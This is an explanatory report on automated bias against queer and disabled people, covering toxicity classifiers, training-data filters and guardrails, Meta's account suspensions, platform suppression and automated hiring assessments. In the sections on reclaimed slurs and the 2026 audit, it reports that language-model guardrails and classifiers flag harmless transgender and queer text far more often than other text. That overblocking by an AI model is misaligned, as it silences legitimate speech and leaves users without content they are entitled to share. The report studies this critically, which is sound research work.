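To check whether such changes worked, Borkan and colleagues needed a test that did not depend on where a website set its threshold. One of their measures is a pairwise score, like the ones for the face classifiers, but it pairs a random harmless comment that mentions a group with a random toxic comment that does not:

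P(score of the toxic comment > score of the harmless comment that mentions the group)

A low value means that harmless comments about, say, lesbians often get higher toxicity scores than abuse about something else. No threshold will then work well for everyone, because one strict enough to catch the abuse will also catch the harmless comments. The team found that a later version of Perspective was less biased on "gay", "lesbian" and "homosexual" than the original, but still biased.

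These tests group comments by the identity they mention and don't account for who wrote them, so they can't detect a classifier that treats the word "gay" fairly but misclassifies jokes gay people make with each other.

### Disability terms in longer sentences

The score of 0.62 is striking partly because the sentence is so short that the phrase "mental illness" dominates it. In a larger test, Hutchinson and colleagues took 1,000 real sentences from Reddit containing "he" or "she", replaced the pronoun with each of 56 phrases for disabled people, and measured how much Perspective's score changed.

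Phrases that disability organisations recommend, such as "a person with dyslexia", raised the toxicity score by 0.007 on average, which would rarely push a comment over a threshold. Phrases they advise against, such as "an insane person", raised it by 0.057. The increase was larger than average for some kinds of disability, even with recommended wording, but the problem seems to be worst in short statements about oneself, such as those people write when introducing themselves to a group. "I am a deaf person" scored 0.44 and "I am a blind person" scored 0.39.

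Later tests found similar bias in other products. *Identification of Bias Against People with Disabilities in Sentiment Analysis* (2021) used 1,126 test sentences and reported statistically significant bias in two toxicity models and four sentiment tools, which rate text as positive or negative. The differences were unlikely to be due to chance, but they may have been too small to affect what a website would do. *Automated Ableism* (2023) extended that work.

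### The classifier cannot see who is speaking

Some queer people use insults as a form of affection. Linguists call this "mock impoliteness" and describe it as a way for them to prepare one another for hostility from outside. *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens* (Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes, 2021) ran tweets by prominent American drag queens through Perspective and compared the scores with those of other accounts. Perspective rated a significant number of the drag queens as more toxic than white nationalists.

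Part of the explanation is that Jigsaw defines toxicity mostly as rudeness. A white nationalist who argues politely for expelling a minority may score low, while a drag queen who greets a friend with an obscenity scores high. The scores may therefore roughly match Jigsaw's definition, and the error comes from using them to measure hate. This comparison covers only scores, and the evidence on account suspensions and deleted posts is separate.

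Reclaimed slurs make this problem harder, because the same sentence can be friendly from one person and abusive from another. In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) selected tweets by people who listed non-binary pronouns in their profiles. Each tweet used a slur in an apparently harmless way, but Detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier, had rated it highly toxic. They removed the slurs to make 109 templates and filled the blanks with eight different terms, from the widely reclaimed "queer" to much harsher words.

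Six trans and non-binary annotators then judged the results, with two annotators per sentence. They judged each sentence twice, first as if its author belonged to the group the slur targets and then as if the author were an outsider. They rated 15.5% of the sentences harmful if an insider wrote them and 82.4% harmful if an outsider did. A classifier given only the text can't match both sets of judgements, because the text is the same in both.

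The team tested Perspective, Detoxify and three language models of the time, GPT-3.5, LLaMA 2 and Mistral. Two numbers describe the results. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and recall is the true positive rate (here, the share of harmful posts that the model flags). F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

For posts by insiders, precision never rose above 0.4, so at least six in ten flags were wrong. The models did worst on 464 sentences in which words such as "us" made it clear that the author was an insider, with a best F1 score of 0.24. GPT-3.5, with no extra guidance, had a precision of 0.05, so about 19 of every 20 posts it flagged were harmless. Few of these posts were harmful, which makes high precision hard to reach, but a moderator using the model would still have removed mostly harmless posts.

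The models relied heavily on the slur. The choice of slur explained at least 19% of the variation in each language model's scores when the model had no information about the author, but at most 5% of the variation in the annotators' judgements. Telling the models that the author was an insider helped little. Adding four worked examples with explanations helped more, and raised LLaMA 2's F1 on insider posts from 0.31 to 0.53. To use that method, though, a platform would have to know which of its users are trans or gay, and many of those users have good reason not to disclose it.

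Dorn and colleagues chose tweets that one classifier had already got wrong, so these error rates are a poor guide to how often software misjudges queer people's posts in general. Newer language models may also do better than these three.

### Harmless slang, and a second kind of filter

Slurs are only a small part of how queer people talk. In *SLAyiNG*, Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues (2025) collected 3,405 sentences that together contain more than 500 queer slang terms, such as "throw shade" (to insult someone subtly). The sentences come from Reddit, podcasts and subtitles. The researchers kept only those they judged harmless, and 33 volunteers checked a sample.

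Two classifiers marked many of these harmless sentences as toxic. One, used to clean a public collection of training text called Dolma, flagged 7.81% of them, and the other, a version of HateBERT, flagged 31.16%. Sentences with reclaimed slurs scored highest, but some drag terms that aren't slurs scored just as high. Many of those drag terms come from Black and Latine communities. Veloso and colleagues did not test a matching set of harmless slang from straight speakers, so these error rates cannot show that the classifiers flag queer slang more often than other slang.

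The Dolma classifier matters beyond moderation because it helps decide what language models learn from. If it removed queer slang from the training data, models would have fewer chances to learn it. Veloso and colleagues tested this explanation on a small model trained on Dolma. They measured how well the model predicted sentences containing each slang term, in bits per byte:

bits per byte = −ln P(text) ÷ (number of bytes × ln 2)

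Here P(text) is the probability the model gives the text. A lower result means the model predicts the text better. The researchers then compared these results with the scores Dolma's filters gave the same sentences.

How well the model predicted a term had no significant link with toxicity scores, but it did with the scores from Dolma's quality filters, which remove text that looks badly written or uninformative. The model was worst at predicting the terms whose sentences these filters rated lowest. (One sentence in the paper states the opposite, but only this reading fits the negative correlation it reports.) Queer slang may therefore disappear from training data mainly because it looks like poor writing.

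The evidence for this is suggestive at best, because it is a correlation across terms in one collection of text. Informal language could both lower a quality score and be harder for a model to predict, even if no filter had removed anything. Veloso and colleagues say only that quality filters "might be" responsible. If they are right, a developer could fix every toxicity classifier and still have a model that handles drag slang poorly.

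### The 2026 audit of filters and guardrails

Software can remove text about a group both before and after a language model is trained. Training-data filters delete text before the model learns from it, and guardrails block whatever they class as unsafe in what users type and what the model writes. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues audited both in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (June 2026). They took 102,727 English documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and picked out sentences that mentioned people's gender or region of origin.

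Two of the four filters they tested are word lists. Hatebase covers slurs, and the Shutterstock list covers sexual vocabulary. The other two are the Dolma classifier and the original HateBERT, which differs from the version Veloso and colleagues used. The three guardrails are Meta's Llama-Guard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, and MD-Judge, which researchers built alongside a safety benchmark. The table gives the share of sentences each one flagged.

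| System | Type | Cisgender mentions | Transgender mentions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock | Filter (sexual words) | 48.5% | 76.8% | 1.6 |
| Hatebase | Filter (slurs) | 5.7% | 3.5% | 0.6 |
| Dolma | Filter (classifier) | 23.0% | 20.5% | 0.9 |
| HateBERT | Filter (classifier) | 0.1% | 0.1% | – |
| Llama-Guard | Guardrail | 21.5% | 38.1% | 1.8 |
| MD-Judge | Guardrail | 33.0% | 48.1% | 1.5 |
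| Qwen3Guard | Guardrail | 43.6% | 68.3% | 1.6 |

All three guardrails and the sexual-word list flagged transgender mentions at least about one and a half times as often as cisgender mentions. Hatebase flagged transgender mentions less often because its slurs mostly target other groups, but a list without anti-trans slurs will also let anti-trans abuse through. Qwen3Guard flagged mentions of non-binary people more often than mentions of men (52.9% against 42.1%), while MD-Judge flagged them less often (23.8% against 31.3%), although the paper's text describes a rise across the guardrails.

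The percentages all come from 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged, so the 76.8% does not mean that the Shutterstock list would delete three-quarters of all web text about trans people. This sampling also makes the filters' rates depend on one another, since a sentence that passed three filters was included only if the fourth flagged it.

The sample also contains advertisements for escorts and webcam performers. If trans people appear in pornographic text more often than cisgender people do, part of the gap reflects material that the filters are meant to remove. A controlled audit would have changed only the word "transgender" in each sentence. The guardrails' verdicts matched the sexual-word list more closely than any other filter, which could mean that the guardrails flag isolated words or that both correctly detect sexual content.

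To try to settle this, Stranisci and colleagues asked two linguistics students to read 500 of the sentences and decide whether they would remove each one. The students would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that the filters flagged and 91.3% of those that the guardrails flagged. One sentence that the paper presents as wrongly flagged comes from a review that praises a drag queen character.

Two students are a small panel, and they did not always agree. They gave the same answer 85% of the time, but both kept most sentences, so they would often have agreed by chance. The usual correction is

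κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The reported κ of 0.46, usually described as moderate, implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 72% of the sentences. The researchers also deliberately included extra sentences on which filters and guardrails disagreed. At least one system must be wrong about each of these, so the students would probably have kept less of the flagged text in a random sample. The exact percentages are therefore unreliable, but the error rate is probably well above half even allowing generously for these problems.

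### What later models learn about the group

A language model learns about a group mainly from the text left after filtering. When a filter removes film reviews or sex-education pages along with abuse, the model trains on fewer ordinary descriptions of queer people. Stranisci and colleagues cite earlier research in which filtering by identity words made models work less well for the people those words describe. A guardrail can then block some of what the model has learned.

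*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) shows how the two stages interact. It compared a standard model with one whose training data had gone through a toxicity filter, and used Perspective to score what each wrote. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the standard model's flagged output and 30.2% of the filtered model's. Filtering had probably removed much of the real abuse from the model's output, so a larger share of what Perspective still flagged was text that merely named a group. The increase does not necessarily mean that the filtered model wrote about gay people more often. As a rough check, one of the researchers read 50 continuations and judged 34% toxic, 32% harmless and 34% unclear.

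Keeping more text does not necessarily help. Veloso and colleagues compared models trained on 25 different mixtures of data and found that models that predicted queer slang better tended to do worse on a test for anti-queer stereotypes. The correlation was weak (−0.34 between prediction error and bias) and could be due to chance. Their explanation is that much of the web text containing queer slang is hostile or comes from outsiders. When they trained a small model further on their own collection of harmless sentences, it predicted the slang better and showed less bias on the stereotype test, though they reported the best of five training runs. If that result holds up, developers need to add text by queer people as well as loosen their filters.

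### What filtering prevents

Abuse silences people too. Brody and colleagues (2024), writing about the lightly moderated platform Gab, cite research linking hate speech to higher stress and higher levels of the stress hormone cortisol in LGBT victims. They also cite findings that exposure to online hate increases prejudice by making readers used to it. Gab pages belonging to the Proud Boys, a far-right group, carried homophobic and violent language about drag queens in the weeks and months before members disrupted drag queen story hours in 2022. The timing does not prove that the posts caused the disruptions, but a queer user would reasonably want a platform to remove such posts.

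Word-based filters are also poorly suited to catching much of this abuse. *Automated Detection of Mainstreamed Transphobic Content on YouTube* (2025) collected more than 49,000 comments from five channels known for transphobic content and identified nine common transphobic narratives that fall below the threshold of moderation policies. The researchers responded by building a better classifier. Dorn and colleagues found that even when slurs were present, Perspective and Detoxify missed more than half of the posts that the study's annotators considered harmful if written by an outsider.

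Filters that catch more abuse usually also flag more harmless text. Veloso and colleagues tested their two classifiers on a separate set of 395 harmful and 395 harmless sentences. The Dolma classifier, which had wrongly flagged relatively little queer slang, caught only 29% of the harmful sentences. HateBERT caught 80%, but it had also flagged nearly a third of the harmless slang.

Moderation and training data may need different balances between removing toxic text and keeping harmless text. On a forum, someone whose comment disappears can complain, and a moderator can restore it. People aren't notified when a filter drops their blog posts from a training set, so these mistakes go uncorrected unless the developer looks for them. Stranisci and colleagues want developers to publish each word list along with how often it flags text about different groups, and to consult members of those groups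 about how the training data represent them.

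## How do social media moderation and recommendation treat queer and disabled users?

A toxicity score is only one of the things that determine who sees a post on a large platform. Suppose a gay bar uploads a flyer for a drag night to Instagram. Software checks its image and text against the platform's rules, and users can report it. If the software or a human moderator finds a violation, the platform can delete the flyer, show it to fewer people or suspend the bar's account, and the bar can appeal. If the flyer stays up, a recommender ranks it in each user's feed based on how likely it predicts that user is to respond.

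Each step can go wrong, and the bar usually can't tell which one did. If only forty people saw the flyer, Instagram may have restricted it, or people may just not have found it interesting. Thach, Mayworm and colleagues (2022) note in *(In)visible moderation* that the processes behind removals and suspensions are largely invisible, which makes bias hard to assess.

### Where errors enter

Sometimes the moderation rules are the problem. In 2022 the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, took up Instagram's removal of two posts that showed trans users without shirts (Hindi, 2024, *Study*). The Board overturned both removals in 2023 and criticised nudity rules that require moderators to tell male bodies from female ones.

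Classifiers also misjudge posts that the rules allow. According to Meta's *Post Honoring Lesbian Relationships* (2026), Instagram removed a Brazilian post about the love stories of older lesbians as hateful conduct. Two of its images used a slur in a reclaimed, positive sense. The Oversight Board ruled that the removal was wrong, according to Attitude's *Instagram suspended more than 100 LGBTQ+ and sexual health accounts in April*. Gestures cause similar mistakes. In a study of Deaf streamers, Wang and colleagues cite a streamer who lost her livestream immediately after raising her middle finger, when she had only meant to say the words "middle finger".

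People can also report an account because they dislike its owner. A queer cabaret performer called Violette told Index on Censorship that opponents repeatedly report the cabaret's account until Meta takes it down. Outsiders can't see who files reports, so they can rarely check such claims.

One mistake can affect several accounts. Bits of Freedom (2026), a Dutch digital rights group, says that when Meta removed one account it often removed others run by the same person, including personal ones.

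Platforms can also limit the reach of posts that break no rule. For months, Instagram hid posts tagged #gay, #trans, #lesbian and dozens of similar words from searches by users who had its sensitive-content filter on, which is the default for teenagers. Meta called this a mistake and reversed it after the newsletter User Mag asked about it, according to Joe.My.God.'s *Meta Sorry For Blocking Instagram LGBTQ Search Terms* (2025).

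Users can't easily appeal these errors when they don't know which post caused the trouble. The owner of The 86, a Melbourne cabaret venue, had 180 days to appeal before Meta deleted his accounts permanently. Gay Express' *Sydney and Melbourne Queer Venues Hit by Wave of Meta Suspensions* (2026) reports that he bought a verification subscription because he had heard it was one of the only ways to reach a human. The Oversight Board's *Multiple Case Decision* (June 2026) upheld a ban over threats against a journalist but found similar faults. It criticised Meta's unclear rules on disabling accounts and noted that Meta does not publish the restrictions it applies to Instagram accounts before disabling them.

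### Meta's suspensions of queer accounts

The current wave of complaints dates from October 2025. By December, more than 50 organisations working on queer advocacy or abortion access said that Meta had restricted or removed their accounts, as Wells reported in *LGBTQ+ and abortion organisations claim Meta is silencing their accounts*. Meta told the Guardian that "any claims of enforcement based on group affiliation or advocacy are baseless", as quoted in Queerguru's *Meta shuts down global accounts linked to abortion advice and queer content*.

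More suspensions followed in 2026. The owner of Club Cobra in Los Angeles found on New Year's Day that its Instagram page had gone. His other venue, Club Chico, lost its page in May, and by June Meta had also suspended the accounts of around a dozen staff members and promoters, according to Wells (2026), in *Meta restores LGBTQ+ Instagram accounts after unexplained suspensions*. In Brazil, at least five prominent queer accounts with more than 1.7 million followers combined disappeared in May. Star Observer's *More Australian LGBTQIA+ Social Media Accounts Shut Down By Meta* lists five venues in Sydney and Melbourne whose owners received unclear or inconsistent explanations, including alleged breaches involving "human exploitation", drugs and guns.

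Meta has suspended the Instagram accounts of several queer venues in San Francisco. In July, Instagram suspended The Stud, a queer bar, after flagging posts that promoted trans events as human trafficking (Maxwell, 2026, *Meta Suspends Another Queer SF Venue's Accounts Amid Growing Censorship Concerns*). Another bar, Powerhouse, lost its Instagram and Facebook accounts on 27 August. The nightclub Beaux lost its third Instagram account in September (Barmann, 2026, *Castro Nightclub Beaux Calls on Meta to Stop Shutting Down Its Instagram*).

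In a case from Virginia, Facebook suspended a national Gay Pride page after the man who runs it shared an advertisement for PrEP, a drug that prevents HIV. The suspension is hard to explain by any consistent rule, because the advertisement showed muscular men in swimming briefs but reportedly no nudity, and he had just seen it on Facebook, which had presumably approved it.

Most of the overall counts come from Repro Uncensored, a nonprofit that tracks online censorship and helps people recover accounts. It counted more than 100 suspensions of queer and sexual health accounts in April 2026. It later counted nearly 400 incidents for the year so far, almost double the number for 2025, according to Women's Agenda's *Meta's crackdown on Australian LGBTQ+ accounts*. Assigned Media's *Meta has a Censorship Problem* says that in late November the group reported more than fifty suspensions of queer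 accounts in a single week.

These numbers rely at least partly on people reporting their own cases through the group's website, so they could rise because there are more suspensions or because more people have heard of the group. The figure of nearly 400 also includes artists and reproductive health organisations. Attitude reported that Meta told the news site Mashable it had since restored many of the accounts the group had highlighted, and that some suspensions had been errors.

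Meta has restored many accounts, often after someone with influence contacted the company. The table draws on *After outcry, Meta reverses suspension of SoMa queer bar's Instagram page* (Wells, Maxwell and Pho, 2026).

| Account | Restored | What happened first |
|---|---|---|
| The Stud, San Francisco | July 2026, after one day | City and state lawmakers criticised Meta |
| Catch One, Los Angeles | 10 September 2026 | A state assembly member contacted Meta |
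| Club Cobra and Club Chico, Los Angeles | 19–20 September 2026 | The Los Angeles Times contacted Meta |
| Several Brazilian accounts | 2026 | The newspaper Folha de S.Paulo contacted Meta |
| San Francisco Trans March | After its 2024 event | Someone with a connection at Meta intervened |

Reporters tend to hear about the owners who seek publicity, so the table can't show how often an ordinary appeal works. *Leather bars have a bone to pick with Meta's moderation machine* (Jimenez Larios, 2026) reports that some San Francisco pages returned within a day and others never did. Meta did not tell the Los Angeles Times why it had suspended the clubs, so even the owners who got their pages back don't know how to avoid losing them again. Catch One's owner estimated that ticket sales fell by as much as 80% while the venue could not promote itself as usual on Facebook and Instagram.

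In May 2026, lawyers for a group of European organisations and venues sent Meta a formal demand to change how it blocks accounts. Bits of Freedom alleges that Meta is breaking the law, which requires platforms to give users a clear and specific reason for a block and an easy way to appeal. Meta has since restored most of the affected accounts, according to the Amsterdam research organisation Waag Futurelab.

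In November GLAAD launched a petition with Repro Uncensored and the campaign group All Out. The Advocate's *GLAAD launches campaign urging Meta to stop censoring LGBTQ+ accounts* (2026) reported that GLAAD called the suspensions "a systemic issue" and said that restoring accounts was not enough. The petition, All Out's *Hey Meta*, calls for an independent investigation, human review of appeals, protection against repeated false reports, and a public explanation with a timetable for repairs. It also blames coordinated reporting by anti-LGBTQ groups. Meta could check that claim against its records of who reported which accounts and when.

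### Does Meta suspend queer accounts more often?

People with no connection to queer life have lost accounts in similar ways. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, describes Camille Hanson, who ran an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers. Meta accused her of fraud and deception, rejected her appeal and told her she could not request another. The founder of a Juneteenth organisation lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers seized them. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let humans review appeals.

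Meta said in March 2026 that it would give AI a larger role in judging accounts and handling appeals, and it later laid off staff who did that work. It says its new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. It also says older tools banned the five accounts the New York Times asked about. The new AI may therefore not be responsible for all the suspensions people blame on it.

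The 13% figure is an average, so errors could fall overall while rising for queer users. The total number of mistakes could also grow if the software reviews many more accounts than the staff did.

To show that Meta treats queer accounts worse, someone would have to compare two rates:

wrongful suspension rate = accounts wrongly suspended in a group ÷ all accounts in that group

A list of queer accounts that Meta wrongly suspended can't show whether queer users face a higher risk than everyone else, because it leaves out the rate for other users. Suppose, hypothetically, that queer people and organisations run 1 million accounts and Meta wrongly suspends 500 of them in a year, or 1 in 2,000. If Meta also wrongly suspends 49,500 of the 99 million accounts run by everyone else, the rate is the same for both groups. If it wrongly suspends only 9,900 of those, queer users face five times the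 risk.

The cases above show that Meta wrongly suspended queer accounts, sometimes on absurd grounds, but not whether it did so disproportionately. There are good reasons to suspect that it did. Instagram's hashtag restriction applied specifically to queer terms, and classifiers that misread reclaimed slurs mostly hurt the people who reclaim them. These are stronger reasons to expect a disparity in post removals and search results than in bans for trafficking or "account integrity", since nobody outside Meta knows what triggers those bans. Meta could test for a disparity without recording anyone's sexuality, for instance by comparing how often it wrongly suspends gay bars and other bars in the same cities.

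### What surveys have found

Surveys can include a comparison group, but they rely on what users remember. For *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences* (2021), Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues surveyed 909 social media users about removals they disagreed with. Political conservatives, trans people and Black people reported having more posts and accounts removed than other users did.

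Conserv ​ative participants' removed posts included misinformation, hate speech and material that was offensive or allegedly so, while trans participants often lost posts about being trans or queer, or posts that a platform had classed as adult although they followed its guidelines. Haimson and colleagues conclude that platforms were often enforcing their rules against conservatives, while trans and Black users more often lost posts that followed the rules or fell into a grey area. This is plausible, but the survey relied on participants' accounts of their own posts, and people are not neutral judges of whether they broke a rule.

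*Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (Ungless, Markl and Ross, 2024) reports a survey of 627 people in the UK who had posted on TikTok. The survey covered removal and suppression, where TikTok leaves a video up but limits its reach. After weighting, 12.8% reported a removal and 14.1% suspected suppression. About half of those who suspected suppression had never had anything removed.

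Disabled respondents stood out. The researchers used a logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of an outcome change with one trait while others stay fixed. For non-disabled people, the coefficient for removal was −0.850. Reversing its sign gives the comparison for disabled people:

odds ratio = e^0.850 ≈ 2.3

Disabled respondents had about 2.3 times the odds of reporting a removal as non-disabled respondents of the same gender and sexuality. For suspected suppression, the odds ratio was about 2.7. Disabled respondents also posted more on subjects that other users had described as prone to removal, but the difference remained when the team took that into account.

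The results for queer users were less consistent. Removals were more common among bisexual respondents (22 of 99) than straight ones (53 of 461), but least common among gay respondents (2 of 44). Straight men reported more removals than straight women, and half of the men who had lost content said it included something others might find offensive. Trans respondents did not report significantly more removals than others, but there were only 20 of them, too few to rule out a substantial difference.

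Only 73 respondents were disabled, and the team made many comparisons without fixing its hypotheses in advance, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The questionnaire also used the word "censorship", which may have encouraged people to see low view counts as suppression.

### TikTok's reach limits and the YouTube disputes

Users who suspect that a platform is limiting the reach of their posts are sometimes right. In December 2019 the German news site Netzpolitik published leaked TikTok rules that required moderators to limit the reach of people they thought likely to attract bullying. The rules gave facial disfigurement, autism and Down's syndrome as examples, and a list of restricted accounts also included queer and fat users. TikTok admitted the policy but said that it was meant as a temporary response to bullying, that the approach was wrong, and that it had already replaced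 the rules.

The policy was an extreme case of the medical model, because it treated the disabled person's visibility as the problem and did nothing about the bullies. Human moderators applied it, so a test of TikTok's classifiers would have missed it. Ungless and colleagues cite 2020 reporting that suggests moderators continued to suppress marginalised users after the leak.

In March 2017 creators discovered that YouTube's Restricted Mode, an optional filter that many schools and libraries use, was hiding videos by queer people that contained nothing sexual. YouTube apologised, and in April it said it had fixed an error and made 12 million more videos visible in the mode, including hundreds of thousands with queer content.

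In August 2019 a group of queer creators sued YouTube and its owner, Google, in California. They alleged that YouTube's software restricted their videos, or "demonetised" them by limiting or removing advertising, because of the videos' subject matter. YouTube denied that its systems penalised videos for words such as "gay" or "transgender". In January 2021 a judge dismissed the creators' free-speech claim because YouTube is a private company, without deciding whether the software discriminated.

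Disabled creators have described the same problem. Wang and colleagues cite one who lost advertising on a video and got it back after replacing the word "blindness" in the title. This suggests the word triggered the restriction, although a second review might have restored the advertising anyway.

### When recommendations expose or pigeonhole people

A recommender can harm someone without restricting anything. For example, Facebook suggested brain-injury groups to a woman who had not disclosed her injury. Wang and colleagues also cite people with bipolar disorder who found advertisements aimed at their condition distressing. The researchers describe the error as mistaking an identity for a preference. People with a condition don't necessarily want to see advertisements about it.

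Recommendations based on a user's inferred sexuality carry an additional risk because they may reveal it to anyone who sees the screen. If a closeted gay teenager hands his phone to his brother, the recommended videos could out him. Until January 2022, Facebook also let advertisers target people by interests related to sexual orientation or health causes. Meta then removed those options, but its own systems could still learn such patterns from what people click.

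Recommendations can be too narrow even when they rest on a correct inference about a user's identity. Ungless and colleagues describe earlier interviews in which queer TikTok users said their feeds reduced them to a conventional version of queerness. Disabled creators face a similar problem with their audiences. Wang and colleagues report that some lose viewers when they post about anything other than disability, which gives them a financial reason to keep posting about it. Some have built their branding around disability or used provocative titles to attract viewers.

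More attention can also bring more abuse. Disabled TikTok creators told researchers that the app had shown their videos to hostile audiences, whose reactions then spread the videos further. A simplified ranking formula shows how this could happen:

score = (value of a like × P(like)) + (value of a comment × P(comment))

Suppose, as an invented example, that a recommender counts a like as 1 and a comment as 5. Real systems use many more signals. Among sympathetic viewers, 10% would like a video and 1% would comment, for an average score of 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15. Among hostile viewers, 1% would like it and 5% would leave an insult, for an average score of 0.01 + 0.25 = 0.26. The recommender would then favour showing the video to hostile viewers, because it counts an insult as a comment. A system that counted hostile reactions against the video could instead stop showing it to anyone, including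 people who would have liked it.

The same incentives can reward people who exploit disability. In research that Wang and colleagues reviewed, disabled viewers complained about popular "social experiment" videos that humiliated disabled people. They had reported the videos repeatedly without result.

### What users gain

The suspensions matter because these platforms are useful. Haimson and colleagues note that trans people rely on online spaces to find community and information and to express changing identities. The Exiles, a San Francisco leather organisation, used Instagram to reach about 77,000 people with education on consent and queer history. It lost its account in 2025 and had not recovered it by August 2026.

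Recommendations can help people find one another before they know what to search for. The woman with the brain injury recognised this benefit even in suggestions she disliked. Someone who has just been diagnosed, or who has only begun to wonder whether they are trans, might welcome a similar suggestion. Platforms could keep much of this benefit by asking people before acting on such an inference, but the question itself would reveal the inference.

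## Do automated hiring and workplace assessments screen out disabled and neurodivergent people?

Job applicants who fail an automated assessment are usually rejected without a reason, so they may not know that anything went wrong. Public evidence about these assessments therefore comes mostly from the few people who complained or sued. None of their cases has gone to trial, and most of the facts in them are still allegations.

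### How a video interview becomes a score

In a one-way video interview, applicants record answers to preset questions without an interviewer. HireVue, a Utah company, sells a platform that runs these interviews and can score them. The American Civil Liberties Union, a US civil rights group, filed a complaint about the platform in 2025. Its *Complaint of Discrimination* describes how the scoring can work. Speech recognition software transcribes the recording, and a language model turns the transcript into features, which are numbers that represent what the applicant said. Another model uses those features to rate the applicant on competencies the employer cares about. HireVue announced in 2021 that it had stopped analysing applicants' faces, so the ratings depend heavily on the transcript.

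Mistakes in the transcript carry through to the rating. Suppose the speech recogniser gets each word wrong with probability e, independently of the other words. The chance that a phrase of n words comes through intact is

P(phrase intact) = (1 − e)^n

If speech recognition software gets 5% of a speaker's words wrong, a three-word phrase comes through intact 86% of the time. The ACLU cites a 2024 study in which speech recognition got about half the words wrong for deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers. At that rate, the same phrase comes through intact 12.5% of the time. If a good answer contains eight such phrases, about seven reach the language model at the 5% error rate, and about one does at the 50% rate.

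This calculation probably overstates the loss, because real mistakes cluster and a language model can sometimes work out the right word from context. But the rating model uses only the features, so it can't distinguish a clear answer that the recogniser garbled from one that was muddled to begin with. Deaf applicants may also answer a slightly different question from the one on the recording if the captions are poor.

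### What US disability law requires of a test

The main US statute, the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) of 1990, bars employers from using a test that screens out, or tends to screen out, a disabled person or a class of disabled people unless they can show that the test is job-related and consistent with business necessity. An applicant can bring a claim by showing that the test screened her out because of her disability, even if disabled applicants do well on average, whereas an applicant who challenges a test over race or sex normally needs group statistics.

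Employers must also choose and give tests so that the results reflect the skill in question and not an applicant's impaired hearing, speech or movement, unless the test is meant to measure those. A job reading the news aloud might justify a test of clear speech, but a job supervising tax advisers over a text-messaging app probably would not.

Before making a conditional job offer, an employer may ask whether an applicant can do the job's tasks, but may not ask whether the applicant has a disability or require a medical examination. This ban applies even if the applicant passes the examination, because it is meant to keep disability and medical information from the employer until the employer has judged the applicant's qualifications.

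The employer must also provide reasonable accommodations, such as captions or extra time, unless they would cause undue hardship. Applicants usually have to ask, which means disclosing a disability to someone who is deciding whether to hire them. They also have to know what to ask for, and an autistic applicant who gets a link to a "short game" has little way of telling beforehand whether it will be a problem.

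### The complaint against Intuit and HireVue

The 2025 complaint concerns D.K., a Deaf Pawnee woman who speaks English with a deaf accent and uses American Sign Language. The ACLU and three other organisations filed it with the Colorado Civil Rights Division on 19 March, according to Public Justice's *Complaint Filed Against Intuit and HireVue Over Biased AI Hiring Technology* (2025). The account below is her side.

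D.K. began seasonal work for Intuit, which makes TurboTax, in late 2019. She earned a bonus every year, and from 2021 she was a Tax Expert Lead, supporting a team of about 400 associates. Her supervisors praised her communication, but one of her early scores was low. Intuit used software to check how closely staff followed their scripts on customer calls. The software misinterpreted her accent and recorded departures she had not made. Her supervisors told her that nobody could fix the measurement, and moved her from phone calls to text chat.

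In 2023 she warned the chair of Intuit's Accessibility Team that HireVue interviews might exclude disabled applicants. The next spring, with her manager's encouragement, she applied to become a Seasonal Manager, and Intuit sent her a HireVue interview. She asked for captions typed live by a trained person. Intuit replied that HireVue had subtitles she could turn on, but she found no such option when she started the interview. She relied on her web browser's automatic captions, which contained more mistakes, and answered about a dozen video questions in an assessment that took three hours.

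Intuit rejected D.K. in August 2024. An email in September advised her to give more concise and direct answers and to "practice active listening". She believes HireVue's software generated this advice because of the email's return address and generic wording.

Both companies deny wrongdoing. HireVue said the complaint wrongly assumed that Intuit had used its AI-based assessment for this interview. Intuit called the allegations entirely without merit and said it provides reasonable accommodations to all applicants. If HireVue is right, the speech recognition errors described above did not cause the rejection, although a person watching the recording could also have marked her down for her speech. Intuit's records should show whether it used the assessment. The claim about captions doesn't depend on this, because Intuit had to give her a fair chance to understand the questions whether a person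 or a program scored her answers. The Colorado agency has announced no finding.

### Tests of personality and emotion

Other assessments involve no speech, such as the consulting company Aon's ADEPT-15, a personality test, and gridChallenge, a game-like test of cognitive ability. The ACLU (2024) complained about these products to the Federal Trade Commission, which handles deceptive marketing. The ACLU had already filed discrimination charges with the EEOC on behalf of a biracial autistic applicant. According to the complaint, as quoted by Legal Dive, the traits that ADEPT-15 scores have an "inherent overlap" with characteristics closely related to diagnostic criteria for autism and other mental health disabilities. Aon responded that its assessments follow legal and professional guidelines and that clients use them alongside other reviews.

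Suppose a hiring test asks whether applicants enjoy meeting new people, and an employer rejects an autistic software tester because she truthfully answers no. The test may have measured her preference accurately, but the job may not require her to enjoy meeting new people, and not enjoying it is more common among autistic people.

Dustin Jones, an applicant who fits the ACLU's description, sued Aon and MarketStar, a company that runs sales teams for other businesses, in December 2025. According to the *Class Action Complaint* (2025), Jones is autistic and has post-traumatic stress disorder, obsessive-compulsive disorder and depression. He applied to be a sales engineer in February 2023, took both Aon tests, and found them odd and unrelated to the job. The EEOC had dismissed his charge and given him notice that he could sue. Such a notice does not decide whether discrimination took place.

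Jones alleges that MarketStar's system rejects people before anyone reads their applications, but he reached the interview stage after taking the tests, which weakens his complaint. He spoke with a recruiter, a sales director and two sales engineers. He says the interviews went well and that he heard nothing after 27 February. The test scores may have influenced the final decision, as he believes, but they did not automatically remove him at the first stage.

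The numbers in the complaint also concern race, not disability. In a 2018 sample of 350 people, Black test-takers scored lower on gridChallenge than white test-takers by an effect size of about 0.5:

d = (average score of one group − average score of the other) ÷ standard deviation

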